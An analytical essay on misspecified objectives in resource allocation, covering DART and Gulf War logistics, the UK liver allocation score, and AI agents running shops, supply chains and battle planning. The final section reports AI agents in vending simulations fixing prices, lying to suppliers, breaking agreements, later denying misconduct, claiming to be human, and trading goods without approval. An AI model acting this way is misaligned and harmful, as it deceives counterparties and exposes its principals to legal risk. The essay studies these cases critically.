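The Transportation Command, created in 1987 to manage military transport in wartime, had never faced a test of this size. Its planners work from a *time-phased* list, a database of the units and cargo that have to move, with their transport needs and the dates when the regional commander wants them to arrive. The planners then assign ports, ships, aircraft and dates. A simplified version of the problem is:

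```
minimize     the sum of  priority × days late            (over everything on the list)
subject to   load on each ship or aircraft ≤ its capacity
             cargo through each port each day ≤ what the port can handle
             no departure before the unit is ready
```

Capacity was severely limited. An M1 tank weighs over 67 tons, and even the C-5, a giant transport aircraft, can carry only one, so armoured divisions had to go by sea. Planners drafted schedules and used simulations to test whether the available ships and aircraft could carry them out, rather than solving the transport problem directly.

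In August 1990 Central Command, which was responsible for the region, had only a draft plan for such a war. The list left out some of the forces and supplies, yet it already required more transport than was available. Central Command kept changing its priorities, and the transport planners often heard of a change only when they had to carry it out. They published schedules at about the same time as the ships and aircraft left.

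One official called the first weeks of the deployment "chaotic and undisciplined". Aircraft sat idle because bases couldn't load them at the scheduled rate, and some ships couldn't carry the cargo waiting for them in port. One Army division had more equipment than authorized, so the ships sent for it couldn't take everything. These failures came mainly from wrong or missing data, which a better objective function would not have corrected.

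### What DART did

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had started DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, before the crisis to show what AI planning research could do for the military. According to *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), a report by BBN, one of the contractors, the developers demonstrated the ideas behind DART on 25 July and 3 August 1990 and installed a first version at the Transportation Command in mid-August. DARPA then redirected the project to support the deployment. Intensive development continued through the autumn, and planners at the Transportation Command and the European Command used DART that winter.

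Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, describe the older planning systems as so slow that creating or changing a list often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. DART put the whole process on the planner's own workstation:

1. The planner loads the list, looks for errors in tables and on a map, and corrects them.
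2. The planner sets the number and capacity of the aircraft, ships and ports.
3. A simulator works out when the listed units and cargo would arrive.
4. Graphs compare the transport needed with the transport available, and each port's workload with its capacity.
5. The planner changes a date, a route or the number of ships, and runs the simulation again.

The planners therefore searched for the best schedule themselves, and DART's faster simulation let them compare more alternatives. BBN reports that DART cut routine plan analysis from three days to one, allowing seven rounds a week instead of two. Berliner and colleagues claim a larger improvement, from days to minutes, in the time between running a simulation and acting on its results. Both can be true, because a full analysis includes work that a faster simulator doesn't shorten, such as checking the list. The two accounts come from people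 who built DART, but the Transportation Command and other commands kept using it for exercises and later crises, which suggests that it was useful.

A faster simulation could not make up for inaccurate data on what had to be moved. The services' databases usually showed fewer passengers and less cargo than turned up, so many transport officials stopped trusting them and telephoned the units instead. Berliner and colleagues noted that planners might need more accurate data now that they could examine it so easily.

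DART is best known for the claim, in the US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), that it had "reportedly more than offset" everything DARPA had spent on AI research in 30 years. The assessment gives no figure for the savings. It also credits DART with scheduling all American personnel and materials sent from Europe to Saudi Arabia, whereas BBN wrote only that DART helped with "portions of this operation". Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cited the Commerce Department for a broader claim, that DART had repaid all US government investment in AI over 30 years, and left out "reportedly".

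According to Commerce Department figures, the Defense Department was spending about $125 million a year on AI research in the early 1990s. Savings in planners' working time could hardly have repaid decades of such research. Large enough savings would have had to come from chartering fewer ships, flying fewer missions or getting forces into place sooner. Measuring them would have required an estimate of what the deployment would have cost without DART. The evidence that DART saved time is good, but neither account gives a calculation to support the claim that it repaid the research.

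### Containers marked "general cargo"

The deployment was late but successful, judged by tonnage and dates. Transport ran up to three weeks behind Central Command's requirements for much of the time, and nearly a third of the ships requested from the reserve fleet sailed ten or more days late. But Iraq did not attack during the build-up, and the Transportation Command had more than five months to catch up. It had substantially met the requirements by the time the war began in January 1991. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1991) also credits Saudi Arabia's accessible ports and airports, where American forces could unload and move enormous quantities of cargo.

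Tons landed were a proxy for usable supplies in the hands of the units, and getting supplies to the units went much worse than landing them. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) explains that American depots packed many containers without adequately describing the contents, and that the papers for many listed only "general cargo". Port staff had to open containers to find out what was inside and where it should go. Usually nobody told a unit that its order had arrived, and other units sometimes took the goods without signing for them. Pyles and Shulman found that deployed Air Force fighters had ample parts, but Army aviation units reported shortages of key repair parts. The managers of those parts in the United States said there were plenty in the region, but that nobody could find them or get them to the units.

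The ports also had too few people and too little equipment to clear the containers as they came in. Suppose a port receives 150 containers a day, and its crews can send on 130 a day if they know what is in each. If they have to open them, they can send on only 100, so the backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 1,500 after a month. An extra ship with 500 containers raises the tonnage landed, but all 500 join the queue and the units receive nothing more. The shadow price of another ship is therefore zero if the aim is to supply units, although a planner who counts tons landed will still want one. In the real queues, new arrivals also often buried the containers already there, which were then among the last to move.

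In this example, accurate labels would fix the data problem and cut the backlog's daily growth from 50 containers to 20. The backlog would still grow because the port lacks trucks and crews, and scoring the plan by tons landed gives no credit for bringing them. A plan scored by supplies delivered to units would send more trucks early, even if that meant fewer containers. A Department of Defense audit found that the agency that ran the loading ports had made no planning estimates of how long ships would need to get through ports, so the regional commander couldn't accurately plan when units' cargo would arrive.

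Poor labelling may have been partly a case of suboptimization. A detailed packing list takes a depot time to write, but the benefit goes to a port crew on another continent. If the depot measures its performance by how much it ships, writing "general cargo" is efficient. The audits show what the labels lacked, but the depots' motives are inferred.

After the war, about 35,000 containers went back to the United States and Europe. Many units left in a hurry and packed without an inventory, so military teams at American ports had to open most of the containers to identify their contents. GAO estimated that late fees on leased containers could exceed $150 million for the trips to the Gulf and back. The Defense Department replied that it had since accounted for nearly all of the returned supplies.

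### Double orders and inflated priorities

Units that didn't receive their supplies ordered them again, although the first order was often already in the region. Suppose a unit needs ten filters, orders them, hears nothing and orders ten more. The depot ships 20. The extra filters lengthen the queue at the port, which delays other units' orders and leads them to reorder too. Anyone who forecasts demand from these orders will overestimate it. Double ordering was mostly a result of missing data, and a unit that could see its first order sitting at the port would have had little reason to place a second. The units were not gaming a measure, because they wanted the supplies and had no score to raise.

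The priority codes on air cargo failed in a different way. GAO found that much of the cargo carried the top-priority code and that some was mislabelled. Crews often loaded whatever had arrived first. Dover Air Force Base handled rations, publications and sundries the same way as critical spare parts for Army aircraft.

Suppose 1,000 tons are waiting at an airfield, 100 of them truly urgent, and aircraft can take 500 tons. If only the urgent cargo has the top code, all of it flies. If 900 tons have the top code, including the urgent 100, and crews load that cargo in order of arrival, only about 56 of the urgent tons fly. If all 1,000 tons have the top code, about 50 fly, the same as if there were no codes. Each requester still has a reason to use the top code, because once 900 tons are marked urgent, cargo honestly marked as routine stays on the ground.

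This is gaming, but it doesn't require dishonesty. An officer who orders rations sees his own soldiers' needs and can't compare them with a helicopter squadron's. The evidence that the codes lost much of their value is stronger than the evidence about why people chose the codes they did, because simple mistakes also played a part. More accurate records of what each container held would not have removed the incentive to game the codes.

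Limiting each requester's airlift space can remove the incentive to overstate urgency. If a unit gets 20 tons a day, it gains nothing by marking all its cargo as urgent, and it has to choose between spare parts and publications itself. Central Command did allocate airlift space this way. According to GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm* (1993), this imposed a degree of discipline on the system and made field commanders aware of how little space there was. By then, large backlogs had already delayed cargo that really was urgent, and Central Command and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to send representatives to the main airfields to reduce the backlogs.

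### Excess stock as insurance

Much of what reached the Gulf was never used. Conrad's *Moving the Force* (1994) reports that General Norman Schwarzkopf, head of Central Command, raised the ammunition requirement from 30 days' supply to 60 when planning for the offensive began. Ships and aircraft brought over 220,000 rounds for tank guns, and crews fired 3,600, or less than 2 percent. About 250,000 tons of ammunition were left over.

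A commander can reasonably defend this as insurance. Iraq was thought to have an army of a million men with some 5,500 tanks, and nobody knew that the ground war would last only 100 hours. Extra stock is worth carrying if:

```
chance of needing it × loss from not having it  >  cost of carrying it
```

If running out of ammunition would be 20 times as bad as carrying extra, the extra is worth carrying whenever the chance of needing it is above 5 percent. In the autumn of 1990, a long ground war must have looked more likely than that. The fact that only 3,600 rounds were fired doesn't show that the decision to carry extra was wrong.

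However, judging whether the extra ammunition was worth carrying also means counting whatever cargo it displaced. The leftover ammunition weighed about 7 percent as much as all the dry cargo that went by sea. Conrad complains that planners asked how much they could get instead of how much they needed, which amounts to treating space on ships as unlimited. He makes the same complaint about the later operation in Somalia, where the Army sent nine ships of equipment and supplies and returned almost 18 percent unused. That example is weaker, because 18 percent seems a modest margin for an operation whose needs were hard to predict.

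Extra stock also works as insurance only if units can find it. If they can locate half of the parts in the region, a 60-day supply lasts them 30 days, and sending more containers may reduce the share they can find. The insurance argument is therefore much stronger for tank ammunition in a known dump than for a helicopter part in an unmarked container. Soldiers made up for some of the missing parts by improvising. GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm Logistics* found that they kept readiness high by stripping broken equipment, trading with similar units and buying from local businesses.

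### Smaller stocks in 2003

After the war, the Defense Department promised to fix its tracking of supplies and began developing an automated system to follow cargo in transit. In the preface to *Moving the Force*, Conrad warned that the deployment's apparent ease could lead decision-makers to draw the wrong lessons. When American forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, they relied less on large stockpiles and more on prompt delivery. Central Command required radio tags on shipments so that staff could follow them.

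Keeping less stock saves transport but makes delays more serious. If a delivery comes ten days late, a unit with 60 days of stock will hardly notice, but a unit with five days of stock will go without for five days. When the military later relied on prompt delivery instead of the stockpiles of 1991, it therefore needed better tracking, but the tracking was still poor. FreightWaves, citing a GAO review, reports that units used the radio tags inconsistently and that many couldn't get into the tracking systems or use them fully. Spare parts ran short, and mechanics took them from other equipment.

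Units again placed duplicate orders. Nextgov's *GAO finds Iraq logistics problems* (2003) reports that hundreds of containers were stuck at distribution points, and that records of what the Army shipped to the region and what its forces received differed by $1.2 billion. Some of that difference may be goods that arrived but were not recorded, so it does not measure losses. GAO's *Defense Logistics* (2003) describes a distribution centre in Kuwait where excess supplies from departing units were spread over many acres. Broken and usable parts were mixed together, some containers were unopened, and the desert was damaging some of the goods.

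In 2003, the region had shortages and surpluses at the same time, as it had with the Army's aviation parts in 1991. Larger stocks might have covered some of the shortages, but they would also have meant more unidentified containers in Kuwait. GAO blamed poor tracking, too little capacity to distribute supplies and a failure to apply the lessons of earlier operations. Requiring radio tags did not by itself solve the tracking problem, because the senders had to do the extra work, as they had with the depots' packing lists.

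## Allocating donor livers in the United Kingdom

Since March 2018, the UK's National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked patients who need a new liver. When a liver becomes available, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, scores each suitable patient on the national waiting list and makes the first offer to the patient with the highest score. The score estimates how much life each patient would gain from that liver, but counts only the next five years. Deaths on the waiting list fell at first, but younger patients ended up waiting months longer than older ones.

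### How the score works

The Transplant Benefit Score comes from two statistical models fitted to the records of past patients. One predicts how long a patient will survive without a transplant, and the other how long the same patient will survive with this particular liver. Together they use 21 facts about the patient, such as age, diagnosis and blood tests, and seven about the donor. Each model produces a curve showing the chance that the patient is still alive on each future day. The area under the curve is the expected number of days alive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for transplant staff, defines the score as the area between the two curves over five years:

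```
score  =  expected days alive in the next five years with this liver
          − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant
```

A patient who can expect 1,600 days of life with the liver and 600 without it scores 1,000. The maximum score is about 1,826, the number of days in five years.

The score governs only some of the livers. Children, patients whose livers have suddenly failed and a few other groups have their own places in the queue. The scheme is also limited to donors who died of brain death. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), if a donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.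 About 2,400 of those livers went to patients selected by score.

### What the five-year limit hides

Take two invented patients, aged 30 and 65, and suppose that doctors know exactly how long each will live:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life with a transplant | 40 | 15 |
| Years of life without one | 3 | 1 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 37 | 14 |
| Gain within five years | 2 | 4 |

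Both patients would live through all five years with a transplant, so their scores differ only because the older one would die sooner without it. The score counts 2 of the younger patient's 37 extra years and 4 of the older patient's 14, so the older patient gets the offer, although the younger would gain 23 more years. Wood's airlift model had the same problem, because its three-month period ended before a new runway could bring a net benefit.

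Doubling the limit to ten years wouldn't change the order, because the younger patient would gain 7 years and the older one 9. The younger patient gains more only if the limit is longer than 17 years. Real survival curves slope down gradually, so the order might reverse at a shorter limit, but a few more years of data may not be enough.

There is still a good argument for treating the older patient first. If another suitable liver arrives in two years, the younger patient will be alive to receive it, and both will have had a transplant. If the younger patient goes first, the older one dies after a year. But the argument fails if new patients with less time left keep joining the list ahead of the younger one. It also leaves out what the younger patient goes through during the extra years of waiting.

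### Who chose the objective

Before 2018, the transplant centre nearest the donor got the first offer. Most centres then chose the sickest suitable patient using UKELD, a severity score based on a few blood tests. A dying patient in Leeds could therefore miss a liver that went to a healthier patient in Cambridge. Patients aged 26 to 39 already spent an average of 172 days on the waiting list, about 40 days more than patients over 60, according to BBC figures cited by TechInformed.

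The Liver Advisory Group, a committee of transplant specialists with patient and lay members, chose the new objective. In 2013 it asked a working unit to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The unit tested three rules on that year's 1,287 registrations and 629 donors. The British Liver Trust, a charity, says that all three goals are important but that each would result in a different person getting the liver.

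| Rule | Who gets the liver | Died or became too ill | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | The centre decides | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | Whoever would die soonest without it | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | Whoever would live longest with it | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | Whoever would gain the most time | 48 | 5,262 |

The unit recommended the benefit rule in November 2014, and the advisory group approved it in principle in May 2015. The benefit rule produced 15 percent more patient-years than the existing system. But the need rule had as few deaths as the benefit rule and only 1.4 percent fewer patient-years, so predicting survival after the transplant added very little.

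Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, trace this to the five-year limit. Most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the first five years after a transplant, so the post-transplant half of the formula hardly varies and the score mostly measures need. The simulated totals come to about four years per patient, which suggests that the simulation also stopped counting at five years and so could not have shown survival beyond that point.

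PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), did point this out. The disease affects the bile ducts and often starts in early adulthood. In the charity's response to the proposal, *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*, Walmsley (2015) agreed that benefit was the best principle but warned that the limit "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. She also objected that the planners' own predictions showed fewer young people and fewer cancer patients getting a liver within a year of joining the list. The scheme started three years later with the limit in place.

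The developers chose a five-year limit because follow-up data were readily available for that period but not for longer. This is a serious defence, since they built the models from patients who joined the list or had transplants between 2006 and 2012, and in 2014 they could not have had more than about eight years of follow-up on any of them. But a five-year limit is also an estimate, because it gives every later year a value of zero. Walmsley cited UK research from 2007 on how long transplant patients live, and even a rough figure based on such work would probably have been closer to the truth than zero. NHS Blood and Transplant later accepted outside estimates of this kind when its own data on survival without a transplant ran out.

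### Deaths before and after 2018

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared national records from before and after the change. In the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival from listing rose, both by more than chance could plausibly explain. Survival after transplant did not worsen. Several of the scheme's developers took part in the study, but the later monitoring also found no significant change in one-year survival after transplant.

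Over a longer period the improvement is less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, depending on the year. The two-year figure was 12 to 14 percent before the scheme and has been 9 to 14 percent since. The pandemic disrupted transplants and lengthened the list, so the worse years don't prove that the score stopped working.

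The score may not be responsible for the better years, because national sharing of livers began on the same day. Sharing would have helped very sick patients at centres with few donors under almost any sensible ranking. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need explain the improvement. The presentation for staff had included a forecast of 45 fewer deaths a year, which was probably too high. Statisticians later simulated the scheme for 2018–19 and got 49 deaths and removals, but 61 patients had actually died or become too ill.

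The figures show that more patients survived in the short run, which supports that part of the defence. They don't show whether the scheme increased the total years patients will live, because giving a liver to a 65-year-old instead of a 30-year-old can prevent a death this year and still produce fewer years of life.

### The correction for liver cancer

Patients with liver cancer were the first group to lose out visibly. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper on how to update the score, reports that in 2018–19 they made up 21 percent of the waiting list but received 12 percent of the transplants. In a simulation, the score ranked a cancer patient first for 5 percent of livers. Presumably, some cancer patients received livers that centres had declined for the patients ranked first.

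*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to The Lancet, describes an absurd prediction behind this. The model predicted that a patient with cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. The scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, each fitted to different people, and nobody had made sure that their predictions were consistent. The data on longer-term survival were also thin, with few deaths recorded after two years, because most patients had by then received a transplant, died or left the list. Even a perfect objective would not have corrected this fault in the predictions.

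The statisticians simulated 14 versions of the score. They rejected versions that ranked cancer patients first for less than 10 percent of livers and versions that favoured them beyond their share of the list. The version they recommended used newer patient records and took its basic survival curves from published research. It raised the cancer patients' share of transplants to 15 percent. By the paper's own measure, it produced 5 percent fewer patient-years than the existing score, with almost the same number of deaths. The planners were willing to give up some of their stated objective for a fairer and more believable result. NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new estimates in October 2022.

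The same paper acknowledged that the recommended version would give fewer livers to younger patients, because people with liver cancer tend to be older. In the simulation, patients aged 17 to 49 got 131 livers, compared with the 156 they actually received. Patients aged 60 or over got 252 instead of 213.

### How much age matters

In 2024 the group behind the Lancet letter published a study of how the scores vary with age. They took the records of about 1,800 patients at the Edinburgh transplant unit who were sick enough to join the list, added representative synthetic data, and calculated the scores. The table gives the median score for each age group.

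| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with one | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally sick by the usual measure, but the older patients scored nearly twice as high. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even when their disease was too mild to qualify for the list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill before they could expect one. The severity scores used in the United States and much of continental Europe did not favour either group.

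Predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days, so almost the whole gap comes from predicted survival without one. If those predictions are right, the older patients do need transplants more urgently, and the fault is ignoring what younger patients would gain after the fifth year. There may also be a data fault, because patients drop out of the waiting-list data when they receive a transplant. Under the old system the sickest usually received one first, which can make survival without a transplant look longer than it is.

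The study shows how the score behaves, not who received livers, but waiting times also suggest that younger patients were at a disadvantage. By 2023, they were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60, according to the BBC. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. That seems too strong, since 131 of 556 livers went to patients aged 17 to 49 in the official simulation of the revised score.

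The age effect was harder to see in the transplant figures than the cancer problem. In 2018–19, patients aged 17 to 49 made up 31 percent of the list and received 28 percent of the transplants. Doctors could also still choose younger patients for the livers they allocated themselves. When people with PSC heard in 2022 that the scheme put them at a disadvantage, the charity PSC Support asked the chair of the Liver Advisory Group about it. The charity reported in *Liver Transplants for PSC* (2022) that it had no reason to believe the claim, and that the scheme's monitoring committee had raised no concerns about PSC.

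Planners had predicted the effect by 2015, and their statisticians described it again in 2021. It became widely known only in 2023, when the BBC and the Financial Times reported on it.

### What patients could see and contest

The Financial Times report centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she found out by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. Doctors couldn't override the score, and patients couldn't appeal against it.

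Patients on the waiting list in 2018 were due to get a letter about the scheme, and the 28 factors in the score were public. But patients can't tell from the factors alone how much each one counts or what the score is designed to maximize. Meredith learned more from an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison, a co-author of the Lancet letter, and his team. With such a calculator, a patient can change the age and see its effect without understanding the statistics.

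The British Liver Trust's guide for patients is careful but can still mislead. It describes the scheme as comparing people's chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. By that measure, someone who would die within a month without a transplant and after four years with one would gain nothing, but the actual formula counts a gain of nearly four years.

Patients also objected that the score ignores quality of life, which a longer time limit would not fix. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, includes an account from someone who waited over three years and by the second year was too ill to work. Another patient itched so constantly that sleep was almost impossible. Such patients may survive for years without a transplant, and those years lower their score even if the patients are miserable. Adding quality of life to the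 score would be difficult because nobody has a validated way to measure it for this purpose. Narayanan and colleagues also warn that weighting years by quality can give disabled people lower priority.

### Revisions and the 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant has changed or suspended parts of the scheme several times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | An untested change went live with an update to the kidney scheme and altered how many patients the system named; staff removed it after eight days |
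| March–July 2020 | Centres chose the patients themselves during the first wave of COVID-19 |
| October 2022 | New estimates and survival curves came into use |
| May 2023 | Being in hospital stopped affecting the scores of patients without cancer |
| October 2025 | A policy update let adult programmes accept four livers at a time instead of three and eased the rules for splitting livers, but kept the benefit score |

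A committee also reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. According to *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response to a draft of the review, the committee's main recommendations included a simpler score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added. The committee also recommended a calculator that patients could use, an appeals process, and that the new score not use age as an unadjusted variable.

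Judging by the original simulation, moving from benefit to need would increase deaths and reduce five-year survival only slightly. That move alone would not help younger patients much, because most of their disadvantage comes from the existing model of need. The change in how the score treats age therefore matters more to them, but it carries a risk. If older patients die sooner than equally sick younger ones, leaving this out of the score will mean more of them die on the waiting list. Narayanan and colleagues would rather collect better data or set a constraint on recipients' ages. A constraint would protect younger patients without forecasting their survival over the next forty years, but somebody would have to decide what share of livers is fair for each age group.

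The review was complete by the end of 2025, when Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead putting it into practice. Rowe is a co-author of the Lancet letter, and Mumford heads the statistical studies of transplants at NHS Blood and Transplant. The review found that some earlier adjustments agreed by the advisory group had not come into force after more than five years, and PSC Support called for computer systems that staff could update quickly. Until a new score has proved fair, the charity wants doctors at each centre to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because that choice has shortened the wait for some people with PSC.

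## AI agents given resources to allocate

Specialists wrote the formula for the UK's liver score, and anyone can test it with a calculator. An AI agent built on a language model usually gets its goal as a few sentences of ordinary English. Since 2025, companies, academics and the US Air Force have tested AI systems on running shops, ordering stock and planning air attacks.

An agent acts for a *principal*, the person or organization whose resources it controls. Some agents in these trials did badly at their stated goal, for instance by losing money when their task was to make a profit. Others scored well by means that most principals would reject, such as fixing prices with competitors. Only the second kind of result shows misspecification. A more capable agent would probably lose less money, but it might also fix prices more successfully.

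### A shop run at a loss

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also told it not to order much more than the machine could hold. The agent could search the web, keep notes, message customers and set prices.

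Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop run by its AI agent, Claudius, lost money. Employees talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It did find suppliers of unusual products quickly. In its first report, Anthropic said it "would not hire Claudius".

Selling below cost was a failure at the task, since it scores badly on the measure the instructions named. But the model's training may have been partly to blame. The Decoder concludes from the experiment that agents without strict guidelines are often too friendly and lack business sense. A model trained to help whoever writes to it will tend to grant a customer's request for a discount, although the owner's profit depends on refusing. If that happened here, the agent was partly pursuing an aim that its instructions did not include.

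The shop became profitable in a second phase, with newer models and better tools, and Anthropic opened branches in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the agent could still be manipulated and made legal errors. The legal errors are closer to misspecification than the manipulation is, because an unlawful sale adds to profit until someone is fined.

### Ordering beer for a supply chain

The *beer game* is a management exercise from the 1960s about a supply chain with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Players pay for the stock they hold and for orders they can't fill, and together they try to keep the total cost as low as possible. They can't talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks.

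Small changes in demand can grow as they pass up the supply chain, which economists call the *bullwhip effect*. If customers want 4 more cases a week and each player adds 50% to be safe, the retailer orders 6 more, the wholesaler 9 and the distributor about 14, and the factory makes about 20 more.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of language models playing all four roles in a supply-chain game with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Many older models had costs about ten times the students', and two models broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. The best setup used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, and had average costs up to 80 percent lower than the student teams'. That setup also shared data among the agents, which the ordinary game doesn't do for its players,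 so some of the gain may come from better information rather than better decisions.

The agents' average results were good, but individual runs differed widely. Even when customer demand was identical, the agents ordered different amounts each time, and the differences grew over the weeks and at stages closer to the factory. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip". Sampling several answers from the model did not remove it, which suggests that it came from how the model made decisions and not just from random variation between answers. One good run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. In another experiment, Claude agents traded employees' belongings without anyone approving the deals. Anthropic ran four versions of that market at once and exchanged the goods according to only one of them.

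Two remedies worked in the beer game. The simpler was a fixed budget that no order could exceed, which stopped agents from placing huge orders when they ran out of stock. The budget resembles Dantzig's limit of three bouillon cubes a day, which he needed because his program perfectly optimized the wrong objective. The beer game agents had the right objective, but needed a limit because they sometimes optimized badly.

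The other remedy was to train the agents further, rewarding them for lowering the cost of the whole supply chain. This gave the largest gains, but it needs data from every company in the chain, and real companies may not want to share theirs. Rewarding each agent only for its own costs would encourage suboptimization, since a wholesaler can save on storage by leaving the retailer short.

### Battle plans in seconds

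In 2025, the US Air Force held a series of trials called DASH, in which software companies' AI tools and military staff drew up plans for the same simulated battles. In the second trial, they had to find ways to strike a set of targets with an assigned mix of aircraft and weapons. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds.

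Breaking Defense (2025) reported this as about 400 times faster, which is correct per plan (0.8 seconds for the AI against 320 for the staff). But some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and the general who presented the results said that a person would have to check them "for the foreseeable future". If each check took two minutes, checking ten plans would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff had needed to write three of their own.

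The tools did better in the third trial, held in Las Vegas that September. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force public affairs article, reports that they produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. The organizers observed no invented facts in the tools' output.

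The comparison somewhat favors the AI tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) shows that the AI figure is for the best of several tools, while the human figure is for typical performance. Air Force training also doesn't usually cover this kind of scenario. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so organizers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Still, these points can't easily account for a gap as large as the one between 97 and 48 percent.

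A viable plan satisfies constraints such as fuel, time and range, but it isn't necessarily the best plan, or even a good one. Paxson's turboprop would also have counted as viable. In the DASH trials, officers still chose among the plans, so nobody had to give the tools a complete statement of what the commander wanted. One participant described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", a starting point for her own work.

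### Profits from lies and price-fixing

Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can run a vending business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which the agent manages stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each model's score is an average over five runs. In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

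Claude Opus 4.6 did well in the competitive version in early 2026, partly by organizing a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism quotes it as writing, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and several simulated months later denied having done so.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and no longer used their other deceptive tactics. Some of those tactics returned in Claude Fable 5. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted it a lower price, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

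In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a vending machine simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It broke 11 agreements, including price-fixing deals it signed while secretly lowering its own prices, as Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports.

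These results show misspecification, at least for an owner who wants an honest business. The balance goes up, but the owner could be prosecuted, because price-fixing is a crime in the United States. Some of the tactics are worse than others. Many human buyers bluff about a rival's quote, and some owners would welcome it. When Opus 5 secretly undercut a cartel, its customers paid less than they would have if it had kept to the deal. Any complaint from the owner would be about the dishonesty and the legal risk.

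It is less clear how much the misconduct contributed to the scores. Retail Systems writes that Opus 5 won only by lying and breaking deals, but showing that would require a comparison with the same model playing honestly. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and scored lower, which suggests that honesty lowered its score. But at its highest setting it also used about five times as many words of reasoning as Opus 4.7. It therefore had to condense its records more than twice as often, and could lose track of details. It also did poorly on a separate Andon Labs benchmark.

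A model may also behave in a simulation in ways it wouldn't when running a real shop. If it treats the simulation as a game, lying to a competitor may be no worse than bluffing at poker. But a principal can't rely on that excuse, because an agent running a real business could mistake it for a simulation.

An owner could forbid price-fixing, but the agent might then turn to the next best tactic, such as controlling a rival's supplies, much as Dantzig's diet program chose a substitute when he limited bran.

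### Goals in words

A linear program optimizes only its objective function, within its constraints. Claudius was given a few sentences about profit and stock and had to work out the rest, including what customers like, what a reasonable price is and which promises a shopkeeper should keep. Nearly all of this came from its training.

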